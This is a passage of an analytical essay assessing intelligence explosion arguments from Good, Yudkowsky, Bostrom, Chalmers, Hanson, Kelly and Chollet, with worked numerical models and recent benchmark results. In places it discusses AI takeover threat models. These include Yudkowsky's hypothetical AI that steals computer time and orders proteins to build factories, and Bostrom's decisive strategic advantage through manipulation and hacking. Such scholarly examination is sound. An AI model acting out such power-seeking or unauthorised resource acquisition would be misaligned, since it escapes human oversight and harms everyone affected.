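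Yudkowsky illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produced in the next step of the chain reaction. At k = 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut the reactor down. If the analogous number for improvements in AI is below 1, the process dies out. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, millions of artificial John von Neumanns accomplish only slightly more than one would, because earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries. If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy. If k is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest quickly without waiting for new chip factories, an intelligence explosion follows.

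Neutrons are easy to count because they are interchangeable. Improvements in AI are more varied, so calculating a multiplication factor k for them means comparing, for example, a faster chip with a better algorithm. That comparison requires a common measure of the capacity to do further AI research, but the measure can exclude abilities such as diplomacy and poetry.

Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence is much broader. He calls it "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high in one's preferences, in many fields, without using too much computation. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Yudkowsky warns, however, that this definition may be a poor one for studying the intelligence explosion. People could ask why fire is hot before they knew what fire was,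 and a premature theory of fire, such as phlogiston, would only have got in the way. To pose the question, he is content to describe intelligence as "smartish stuff coming out of brains".

This is reasonable as long as the question is whether the loop accelerates, but his story of an explosion requires a wider range of abilities. In it, an AI first rewrites its software and buys or steals time on other computers, which takes only programming and hacking. Then it works out how proteins fold, orders custom proteins from laboratories by email, and uses them to build molecular factories that make faster processors. For this, the machine has to be good at biochemistry and at dealing with the outside world. Even so, it need not be one general mind. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the structures of most proteins, and it can do only that step of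 the story. A machine that was good at building specialists could do much of the rest, provided that it knew which ones to build.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's survey *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), which Yudkowsky recommends as an overview, also defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains. Of two agents equally able to achieve their goals, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. Halving the computing power an AI needs therefore makes it more intelligent by this definition, but not by Legg and Hutter's. But Muehlhauser and Salamon's feedback loop starts with an AI that is better than people at designing AI. Ability across many domains matters for what such an AI could then do in the world.

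Their definition answers a complaint that many experts had made. Asked when human-level AI would arrive, Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American association for AI research, replied that he did not consider "human-level intelligence" a meaningful notion. The AI scientist Alan Bundy called the concept not well formed, according to MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013). The complaint applies less to Good's definition, which does not mention a human level and only lists activities and specifies who does better at each.

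Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes closest to treating intelligence as one variable. It contains this equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As the system becomes more intelligent, it can contribute more of the effort itself. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, works through two cases. If the system's contribution is proportional to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially (growth exponent p = 1). If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth approaches a constant rate (p = 0). If recalcitrance instead fell in inverse proportion to intelligence, p would be 2. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's fastest-growing example, intelligence doubles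 in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18.

Benthall points out that Bostrom provides no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, and no definition of intelligence that would let anyone measure it, so these dates are less precise than they look. We can use the equation to work out what would follow from a given assumption about recalcitrance, but not to determine which assumption is right.

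The argument does not need general intelligence either. Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", a looser requirement than Good's because it tolerates a few weaknesses. Benthall observes that the explosion requires only the domains concerned with increasing intelligence. Bostrom lists "intelligence amplification" as one of six "cognitive superpowers", alongside strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. If skill at intelligence amplification replaces intelligence in the equation, the mathematics stays the same.

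The difference is in the conclusion. Bostrom is concerned that the system would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead big enough for world domination. Strategy, manipulation and hacking could matter as much as AI research for gaining that lead. If intelligence is a single variable, these abilities all rise together automatically, but if there are six variables, someone has to show that amplifying intelligence raises the other five, or that one of them is enough to gain the advantage.

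Bostrom also uses a single line to make a claim about timing. He places the village idiot and Einstein close together on it to suggest that AI might pass from one to the other very quickly. Brundage (2015) discusses this comparison in a review of the book. Good similarly thought that most of the work would be over once a machine had reached the level of an ape. Bostrom's claim depends on the single line, because if an AI can be an Einstein at mathematics and a village idiot at planning a journey, there is no single moment at which it passes either of them.

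Critics of the explosion can also rely on a common ability. Benthall argues that getting better at anything, including self-improvement, partly means getting better at prediction, so if prediction is hard to improve, there will be no explosion. Benthall models prediction as Bayesian inference, in which a system starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data, and considers four ways to improve it. The system can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently change its prior, which by definition is whatever it did not learn from data. It can also gather better data, but that depends on the outside world.

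This is a good reason to doubt that a program could become superintelligent by reasoning alone on one computer, with no new information, but it is a weaker objection to the loop that Good describes. Perfect calculation is an upper limit, and Benthall doesn't estimate how far below it a system would start. A machine that designs a successor also isn't limited to its own prior, because it can build what it has learned from data into the successor's starting point.

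## Chalmers's version of the argument without intelligence

Good's loop keeps going if each machine can build a successor that is better at designing machines, whatever else the machines can or can't do. In 2010, Chalmers turned this idea into a formal argument with two premises, neither of which refers to intelligence. He presented it under the heading "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", for readers who doubt that there is any single thing called intelligence and for those who think the concept applies to people but may not apply to machines.

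The argument uses two capacities, which Chalmers calls G and H. G is self-amplifying, meaning that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. H is a capacity that people care about. If people can create systems with more G than they have, G will explode, and if enough G always brings H with it, H will explode too. In Good's argument, intelligence is both G and H. Chalmers suggests that G could be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

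Most of the capacities that people hope for or fear from an explosion are examples of H. Chalmers lists the capacities to do science and philosophy, create weapons, take over the world, bring about world peace and be happy. Many of these don't amplify themselves. Being happy, for example, doesn't make a system good at creating happier systems. Such capacities will explode only if they are correlated with one that does amplify itself.

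Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argue that worries about superintelligent systems seizing power don't rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. The systems need only be very good at tasks that help in gaining power, such as running misinformation campaigns, developing military technology or making money on the stock market. They think "supercapability" would be a better word than "superintelligence". In Chalmers's terms, supercapability is an H, or several of them.

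### Parameters and tracking

Chalmers defines a parameter as a function that gives every cognitive system a positive number. A parameter measures a capacity if systems with more of the capacity always get higher numbers. He adds in brackets that we might also want the sizes of the numbers to correspond to degrees of the capacity. The argument needs this condition because it compares ratios, and rescaling a parameter changes its ratios.

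G′ measures a system's ability to create systems with G. If the best programmer a system could create would score 110, that system's G′ is 110, whatever its own score.

Two relations connect the parameters:

- G strictly tracks G′ if, whenever one system has more G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. A system that is 10% better at programming can then create systems that are at least 10% better at programming.
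- G loosely tracks H if, for every level of H, there is some level of G that guarantees it. Every system above that level of G is then above that level of H, however large the increase in G has to be.

G is self-amplifying relative to us if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if G strictly tracks G′ among all the systems "downstream" from people. A system is downstream if people created it, either directly or through a chain of systems that each created the next, and G rises at every step.

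G needs a measure that doesn't refer to what a system can create. If "programming ability" meant the ability to create good programmers, G and G′ would be the same number by definition. Strict tracking would then be trivially true, but no system could create one with more G than its own. A score on a fixed set of programming tasks avoids this problem. Whether systems with higher scores can create systems with higher scores is then a question of fact.

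### The derivation, with numbers

The first premise is that G is self-amplifying relative to us. The second is that G loosely tracks H among the systems downstream from us. Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, some future systems will have far more G than people have, and some will have far more H.

Suppose that people score 100 on G and that the best system they can create scores 110.

1. Call people AI0 and the system they create AI1. AI1 has 1.1 times as much G as people. Chalmers calls this ratio δ.
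2. By strict tracking, AI1's G′ is at least 1.1 times that of people. Theirs is 110, so AI1's is at least 121.
3. AI1 can therefore create AI2 with a G of at least 121, which is at least 1.1 times its own.
4. AI2 has at least 1.1 times as much G as AI1, so its G′ is at least 1.1 × 121, or 133.1, and it can create AI3 at that level.
5. The same step works every time. After n generations G is at least 100 × 1.1^n, which eventually passes every finite level.
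6. By loose tracking, a high enough G guarantees any level of H, so H eventually passes every level too.

The logic is sound, but step 2 compares a machine with its human creators. Proportionality therefore has to hold between people and the first machine, which may work quite differently, as well as between one machine and the next. As in Good's argument, the comparison also has to be with the whole team that creates AI1, so the figure of 100 must be the team's programming ability, not its best member's.

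The table compares this chain with two others that start the same way. In one, each generation adds a fixed 10 points. In the other, the percentage gain halves with each generation, as in Chalmers's example of diminishing returns.

| Generation | G with proportional gains | G with fixed gains | G with halving gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 115.5 |
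| 3 | 133 | 130 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 200 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 590 | 121.4 |

G rises a hundredfold by generation 49 with proportional gains, but never does with halving gains. Strict tracking fails at the first machine in the halving chain, which has 10% more G than people but a G′ of 115.5, only 5% above theirs.

The number of generations depends heavily on the size of the first improvement. A hundredfold rise takes 463 generations if people can create a system only 1% better than themselves, but seven if they can create one twice as good.

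Strict tracking also fails with fixed gains, since the first machine can create only a 120 and not a 121, but G still passes every level. Ord shows that this can happen even if gains shrink from one round to the next, as in 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, because the sum of that series grows without limit. Chalmers therefore doesn't need proportionality to show that G becomes arbitrarily large. Without it, though, the process can be very slow. With fixed gains, a hundredfold rise takes 990 generations. At one generation a month, that takes more than 80 years, compared with about four years with proportional gains.

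Chalmers's derivation contains no dates, so to conclude that the machines will arrive soon, he adds the premise that systems above the human level will run on hardware much faster than the brain. If every generation took the same time, strict tracking at exactly the proportional rate would give exponential growth, with a growth exponent of 1.

The second premise can be true while H rises extremely slowly. Suppose that H is the base-10 logarithm of G, so that people have an H of 2. After 49 generations G has risen a hundredfold, but H has only doubled. A hundredfold rise in H would take nearly 4,800 generations. Loose tracking holds the whole time. It also allows H to fall for a while, so a machine that designs well and negotiates badly isn't a counterexample, provided that much better designers eventually become better negotiators. A capacity with a ceiling, such as skill at noughts and crosses,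 can't satisfy the premise as stated, because it can't improve beyond perfect play however much G rises.

### Whether people can create something better than themselves

Strict tracking does not produce an explosion unless people can create a system with more G than they have. Suppose that every system could create systems with at most 90% of its own G. A system with 10% more G would also have 10% more G′, so strict tracking would hold, but G would fall from 100 to at most 90, then 81, and so on.

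*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) gives a formal reason why this might happen. It ties a machine's intelligence to the size of the ordinals it knows. Ordinals are numbers that extend counting past infinity. A designer would presumably know its successor's code and know that whatever the successor believes about mathematics is true. The designer would then know at least one ordinal larger than any the successor knows, so the successor would be less intelligent. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so a chain of machines each designing the next would eventually have to end.

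The assumption about what the designer knows doesn't fit how people make AI now. Nobody who trains a neural network knows that all its mathematical beliefs will be true, and usually some are false. The argument also leaves open whether machines could produce an explosion by collaborating on a design.

In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers answered a related argument from the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord. Bringsjord had claimed that ordinary computers can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can, and therefore that AI can't lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same computational class, so there may be plenty of room above Einstein within it. The same reply works against a measure based on ordinals, because two machines could know the same ordinals and one could still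 be a far better programmer.

A teacher in the audience at a talk Chalmers gave in Berkeley raised a more awkward case. If we could train a superteacher, someone who teaches better than every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching. There would then "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion, but nobody expects one. Chalmers doubts that people could train the first superteacher. He also doubts that a teacher who is 10% better can make pupils 10% better at teaching, and thinks that the limits of the brain might lead to diminishing returns. He says that designing AI may differ from teaching in both respects. Because the two arguments have the same form, any difference has to come from facts about AI research.

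### Weaker premises

Among other changes, Chalmers relaxes the premises so that the tracking relations need to hold only within one type of system, such as neural networks, as with the original thesis. But a type can have its own ceiling. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might be far less intelligent than the best system achievable with the same computing power. To get past that ceiling, the chain would have to switch to another type, and the relaxed premise doesn't cover the switch.

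Proportionality has to last only until G and H are high enough. Chalmers allows that G might have to rise a thousandfold to raise H a hundredfold, which would take 73 generations in the example. The objection that the laws of physics must eventually stop the growth therefore succeeds only if they stop it before G and H get that high.

G can also track H′, the ability to create systems with H, instead of H itself. Chalmers finds it implausible that better designers would be happier, but somewhat more plausible that they would be better at creating happy systems. The happy systems could be the next designers in the chain or offshoots that design nothing. This is the same idea as Bostrom's indirect reach. It weakens the conclusion, because better designers might be able to create happy systems but never do so.

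Finally, Chalmers allows G and H to be jointly self-amplifying, so that high values of both lead to significantly higher values of each. G then doesn't have to amplify itself on its own. For example, better programming alone might soon be limited by the chips, and better chip design alone by poor software, while a system that is good at both could create one that is better at both. Chalmers mentions this version in half a sentence and doesn't work out how strong the links between the two capacities would have to be.

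### How much of the single quantity remains

In *The Singularity - Overview and Framework*, Danaher (2012) concludes from Chalmers's argument that the dispute over general intelligence is a "red herring". He is right if the dispute is only about general intelligence. We can say that one system is a better programmer than another without comparing skill at poetry with skill at chess, and showing that machines have no general intelligence refutes neither premise.

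But the argument still contains a quantity that raises itself, though a narrower one than intelligence. G gives every system a number, so any two systems can be compared, and δ is a ratio, so statements such as "10% more" have to be meaningful. Programming ability may also be several abilities. If one system is better at finding bugs and another at inventing learning algorithms, someone has to decide how much each ability counts. Measuring programming ability is still a smaller task than measuring intelligence. With one type of system and a hundredfold rise, we have to compare only about fifty systems in a single line of descent, and a measure chosen for its relevance to building AI is easier to defend than one that covers all of thought.

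The joint version uses two quantities, with no way to convert one into the other and no overall ranking of systems. If one system programs better than another but designs worse chips, neither ranks above the other. A successor counts as progress if it is higher on both scales, though each scale must still measure how large the gains are.

Danaher finds the explosion plausible but says that it depends crucially on self-amplifying capacities existing and on no limits of intelligence or resources standing in the way. He could not give a probability for all of that, although he put the chance of creating AI with greater than human intelligence at about 75%.

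### The evidence for proportionality

Strict tracking between G and G′ is the proportionality thesis stated without intelligence. Chalmers calls the original thesis the most crucial assumption in his argument but offers little direct support for it. He predicts that 10% gains in capacities related to intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs, and so to gains of much more than 10% in the next generation. As an example, he says the difference in design ability between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet it seems to have made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

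Thorstad points out that the prediction only restates the thesis, so the Turing example is the thesis's only support. The first of his two objections is that the example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. A sceptic can agree that gains were proportionate or better then, and still doubt that they would stay that way through a long process of self-improvement.

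The argument for I. J. Good's loop needs evidence about machines better than people, and the Turing example provides none. In the numerical example, proportionality has to hold from a G of 100 up to about 10,000, while Turing and the average person are both at or below 100. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds, but it doesn't rule out an explosion. Falling returns over a limited range are some evidence against one but not proof, for the reason Ord gives about growth data in general.

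Thorstad's second objection is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design a computer. So the example is about design ability, and doesn't show that more intelligent people are better designers.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh had made a related complaint, which Yampolskiy (2017) discusses in *The Singularity May Be Near*. Walsh thought that the idea of a singularity involves confusing the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. As an example, he quoted Chalmers's remark that if people produce AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. The example fits poorly, because in that passage people make the improvement, and Chalmers is arguing only that AI will pass the human level. But the distinction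 matters, because it is the difference between G and G′ in Chalmers's notation, and he has to defend the claim that they rise together.

An obvious reply to Thorstad is to talk about design ability throughout, as the version with G does. Thorstad considers this and finds that the Turing example then fails for two reasons. It isn't clear that Turing's computers had any design ability, or that Turing had only slightly more of it than an average person. What he designed is good evidence that he had far more.

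Both points seem right, and the definition of G strengthens the first. A computer that can't design anything has much less design ability than its designer, so people in Turing's day couldn't create a system with more G than their own, and the chain couldn't start. Comparing a computer with "nothing of importance" is also a problem, because anything is infinitely many times greater than nothing, and the comparison would therefore fit any claim about ratios. Comparing two computer designers, one a little more able than the other, would have been a better test.

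Chalmers already treated the proportionality thesis as an open question in his 2012 reply, more than a decade before Thorstad's paper. He calls it "the key issue", says that his arguments' success may largely depend on it, and is mildly disappointed that none of the commentators focused on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had objected that a series of increases reaches a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each step. This answers the formal objection, but the dispute is over whether AI systems can keep taking steps of that size.

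Chalmers admits that he has no conclusive argument that AI far beyond human level is possible, but he thinks it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to exhausting what computation can do. That is a good reason to believe that much more capable systems could exist, but a weaker reason to believe that each generation could find the next one, since a long gap in the series would stop it.

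Chalmers can fall back on an argument from speed and numbers. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a being might be as far above people as people are above dogs, even if its methods of thinking were no better than people's. Its abilities could be enough to transform the world, but this version of the argument no longer depends on the proportionality thesis.

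### Where the explosion could fail

Chalmers sums up his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and each part can fail. A structural obstacle is anything that prevents a capacity from amplifying itself. People might already be near the upper limit, they might be unable to create anything better than themselves, or the returns might diminish. A chain of small improvements might also get stuck at a design that no small change improves. Chalmers thinks this less likely because there are many ways to vary a design, and a designer can foresee a promising design that is very different from the current one and move directly to it.

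Manifestation obstacles arise when systems could create better successors but don't. Chalmers thought in 2010 that these were the most serious kind. Some are circumstantial, such as a war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational. Governments might forbid the work, although cadets and staff at West Point told Chalmers that the US government would not, because another country would then get there first. The machines might also refuse. Bales and colleagues describe an argument by Peter Salib that an AI might be unable to control the goals of an improved successor and might therefore see self-improvement as a risk. Chalmers notes that a single machine that greatly valued creating better machines could set off the explosion if it came first, although other advanced machines might block it if it came later.

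Chalmers says in a footnote that resource limits might count as either kind of obstacle, and that this doesn't matter much for his purposes. If AI researchers run out of chips, we could say that they lack the capacity to create a better system, or that they have it and circumstances prevent them from using it. But the choice affects how much his conclusion tells us, because he concludes only that G will explode *absent defeaters*. If a shortage of chips counts as a defeater, this could be true even if every real attempt at an explosion would run out of chips.

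A correlation obstacle would not stop G from increasing, but it would limit which other capacities increase with it. Programming ability might rise without limit while the ability to solve scientific or social problems, wage war or make peace stayed where it was. Chalmers regards the strength of these correlations as an open question, and warns that capacities that go together in people need not go together in machines. He suspects that enough capacities will rise with G, or with the ability to create systems that have them, to make any explosion interesting.

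## The objection that improvement happens one domain at a time

Chalmers's argument does not require general intelligence, but it does require some capacity that each generation of designers can raise in the next. Several critics think improvement rarely works this way, because people and machines get better at particular things, by different methods and at different speeds. If this is true only of activities such as chess and diplomacy, it limits how broad an explosion could be, but machines could still design successors that are better at designing machines. That process may fail if the skills used to design machines also improve separately and slowly.

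### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave a simple version of the objection in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017). It comes to this:

1. Intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, which vary separately.
2. Things that vary in many separate ways don't fall on a single line from less to more.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and nothing can explode past human intelligence.

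One of Kelly's examples is the squirrel, which remembers where it hid thousands of acorns and so beats people at one kind of memory. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang also objects to placing intelligence on a single line. In *Why computers won't make themselves smarter*, he says that one assumption of people who expect an explosion is that a single number can usefully capture intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. Height and weight vary separately, but an adult is bigger than a toddler however we combine the two. In the same way, a machine could be ahead of people on every dimension. Whether the abilities of AI systems rise together is a statistical question. In the 2012 symposium on Chalmers's paper, the philosopher Daniel Dennett raised the related worry that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too centred on humans to measure anything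 else properly. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion in it would still matter a great deal.

Kelly's objection applies only to the version of the argument that treats intelligence as a single quantity. A loop in which machines design better machines requires improvement in only one or a few of his dimensions of intelligence, and if those dimensions vary separately, one can rise a long way while the others stay the same.

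### Hanson's theory of betterness

Robin Hanson tests the argument by changing a word. In *The Betterness Explosion* (2011), he imagines someone who discovers the basics of a theory of betterness. This person uses the theory to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also to produce a better theory of betterness. After a few rounds, the person is so much better at everything that taking over the world is easy. Nobody worries about this, and Hanson thinks the usual story about intelligence is much the same story:

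1. To call something intelligent is to say that it has a great many useful mental abilities, not that it has one particular ability.
2. Theories that improve abilities usually improve only a narrow range of them.
3. So there is probably no theory that would let a machine quickly make itself better at everything.

Hanson allows one exception. A drugged person may improve at many things at once when the drug wears off, but only because the drug was holding all of them back.

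Good's own sentence barely changes under the swap, since he already wrote of "even better machines". The betterness story sounds silly because a person's jokes and investments have no common mechanism, and improving either does nothing for the theory. Defenders of a general explosion therefore need some evidence that mental abilities have more in common than jokes and investments do. But the story isn't silly if we replace "betterness" with "skill at designing AI". Someone finds a better way to design AI and uses it to build a system that designs AI better still. This may be false, but it's fairly clear what would make it true.

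Hanson could repeat the argument for AI design, which takes programming, mathematics, chip design and good judgement about which experiments to run. Premise 2 therefore still has some force against a loop in machine design, but less than before, because far fewer skills are involved and they have more in common.

Hanson's target is also narrower than Good's conclusion. He disputes the idea that *one* machine could overtake the rest of the world within days or weeks. He explicitly sets aside the claim that the world as a whole will get smarter at a faster rate, and in a 2017 post he estimated that an economy run by machines might double every month, compared with about every twenty years for the world economy now. Someone could accept everything in *The Betterness Explosion* and still expect machines to far surpass human abilities.

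### Small tools and deep insights

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008 and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints both exchanges.

Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools, each useful for improving the others, and plans to keep improving them in private until it can dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knows is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubts that seeing modern software would have made much difference.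 Most tools depend on thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. He therefore thinks it unlikely that a small team, or a single AI, could advance faster than everyone else.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. If a tool accounts for 5% of a team's performance, making the tool 50% better makes the team only 2.5% better, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half of the team's performance, the gain is 25%. Even if a first improvement of 50% leads to a second of 10%, a third of 1%, and then no more, the team ends up only about 67% more productive, which won't beat a world with a thousand times as many people. Copying and pasting saved writers some typing but didn't make them better at thinking of good sentences. An AI that improved its own thinking would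 be improving the part that accounts for most of its performance.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson emphasized knowledge. He compared a mind to New York, which is valuable because of the people and businesses in it. A better street plan in an empty desert wouldn't attract many of them. He cited the AI researcher Doug Lenat, who concluded from his program Eurisko that machines learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat went on to build Cyc, a huge collection of hand-coded knowledge. Yudkowsky put more weight on design. Chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people, but they can't do any science. He guessed that about ten more insights into intelligence were needed, and pointed out that some insights, such as the scientific method, speed up the collection of everything else. Hanson answered, citing research on innovation, that the great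 majority of innovation consists of small gains.

Language models have since supported part of each side's position. Hanson said in 2011 that machines would have to acquire the knowledge people already had, and training on human writing does roughly that. But language models acquire it through a general learning method, whereas Cyc's builders entered knowledge by hand. The same method works for law, chemistry and programming.

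Hanson's point about small insights applies to machine design as much as to anything else, since AI research also advances through many minor improvements. The point counts against a lone machine improving itself in a basement, but it is much weaker against a population of AI researchers, because a million copies working on different problems are a large community of builders and users.

### Chollet on minds and their surroundings

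Chollet's essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), written two years before he proposed his own measure of intelligence, contains two separate arguments. The first runs as follows:

1. No method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems, so there is no general intelligence.
2. Every intelligence is therefore specialised for particular problems, in a particular body and environment.
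3. So improving a brain on its own can't raise intelligence indefinitely. The mind, its senses and its surroundings have to develop together.

Chollet compares improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting more output. He also doubts that a newborn human brain could learn to control an octopus's body, and points to children who grew up in the wild and never acquired language.

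The first premise refers to the no-free-lunch theorems, the best known of which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997. For example, suppose that a program is given the first two of three coin flips and has to predict the third, and that all eight possible sequences are equally likely. After two heads, one of the two remaining sequences ends in heads and the other in tails. The same is true after any other start, so every rule for predicting the third flip is right half the time, whether it predicts that patterns will continue or that they will break.

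The result depends on giving every sequence the same weight, but in the real world some sequences are more likely than others. Yudkowsky makes this point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), using three rules for predicting coin flips. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second, Laplace's rule, adds one to the number of heads so far and divides by the number of flips plus two. The third uses Laplace's rule but also checks for repeating patterns. The table shows each rule's predicted chance of heads after 300 typical flips in four different worlds.

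| Rule | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Heads, tails, tails, repeated | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule with a pattern check | 73% | 7% | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the third world the next flip is heads, so the fixed rule looks better there than it is. It gives the same 73% before every tail.

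The fixed rule suits one world, Laplace's rule suits any coin with a steady bias, and the pattern check adds worlds that repeat. The more general rules make a few worse guesses at the start as a result. Yudkowsky places people further along this sequence, and beyond them an ideal predictor that could learn any pattern a short program can generate, though no computer could run it. People aren't completely general. They can work on the Moon, where an octopus can't, because the Moon still follows regularities they know from Earth.

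So the theorems show that anyone who claims generality has to specify a class of problems, as Chollet later did with his "scope". They don't show that the class has to be small. They also can't explain why people build rockets and chimpanzees don't, because they apply equally to both.

Premise 2 may still be true, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs *some* experience of its surroundings, but asks why it should need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind, far surpassed the best human players after three days of playing against itself. Chollet also argued that if brains mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, and they don't. Yudkowsky replies that human brains differ very little. John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster,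 so his career is weak evidence of what a machine that much larger or faster could do.

AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence about intelligence in general, because Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly and most of life doesn't. It is better evidence about machine design, where a computer can also run much of the practice and score the results. In a forum discussion titled *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a commenter remarks that on Chollet's definition a self-improving AI would simply be highly specialised in being a self-improving AI. A loop confined to machine design needs no more generality than that. The AI would specialise in working with code, papers and test results in a data centre, where it already runs.

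Two contributors to the 2012 symposium had anticipated parts of Chollet's argument. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed the body's role in intelligence, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture's. Chalmers replied that if intelligence needs these things, engineers can supply them by putting the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or by simulating a brain along with its surroundings. He conceded that this might take more resources than simulating a brain alone. Heylighen also suggested that a lack of values could slow an explosion until it levelled off. He argued that values require a rich environment, so Chalmers thought the problem would disappear for an AI that had one.

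Thorstad cites Nunn and the philosopher Jesse Prinz as doubting the concept of general intelligence. Chalmers's reply to Prinz deals with a different argument, that superintelligent beings are probably simulating us and would destroy us before we became a threat. Chalmers thinks most simulations would run unobserved and pose little danger to their creators, and his conclusion already makes an exception for catastrophes. He answers the doubt about general intelligence with the argument about G and H, which doesn't use the concept.

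### How AI systems have done on Chollet's tests

Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were extremely specialised in tasks such as playing Go or classifying images. He later designed the ARC tests to check for broader ability. They use puzzles that people find manageable, built so that a system can't rely on having seen similar ones. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces static puzzles with interactive environments that the system has to explore.

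Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the ARC-AGI benchmark. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on the second version and 100% on the third, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

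The 100% came from a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Nearly thirty points therefore depended on the setup. Chollet could fairly cite this as support for his view that intelligence isn't in the brain alone, but it doesn't help his conclusion much, because the setup is software, which AI systems can write.

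These scores make the 2017 description of AI out of date. Systems now solve unfamiliar puzzles that their developers did not prepare them for individually, and their success rate rose from almost zero to nearly 100% in months. But the scores don't show that a system good at such puzzles is also good at designing its successor.

### Science as a loop that hasn't exploded

Chollet's second argument doesn't depend on what intelligence is:

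1. Science already improves itself, since its discoveries become tools for making further discoveries.
2. Its progress has nevertheless been roughly linear, because bottlenecks appear, discoveries get harder and researchers have more to learn before they can contribute.
3. AI that improves AI would be another loop of this kind, so it would also make roughly linear progress.

Chollet mentions robots that build better robots, empires that conquer the means of further conquest, and investors who reinvest. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 passage in which the technologist Ramez Naam had already made the same point about companies. Intel uses its own products to design better ones, but its growth slowed as the company got larger. Naam argues that this happened because every such loop meets others that work against it.

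Yudkowsky objects first to the word "linear". World output has long grown exponentially because people find ways around bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's claim that no complex real system grows by a constant percentage. But it doesn't show that growth would become explosive, since steady exponential growth means a growth exponent of only 1.

In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress in physics, mathematics and medicine had been linear, but he blames human bureaucracy, which he doesn't expect to find inside a single AI. He offers no evidence that bureaucracy is the cause. Chollet's claim that mathematics was advancing no faster than in 1920 may also no longer hold, since he made it before AI systems could prove new theorems.

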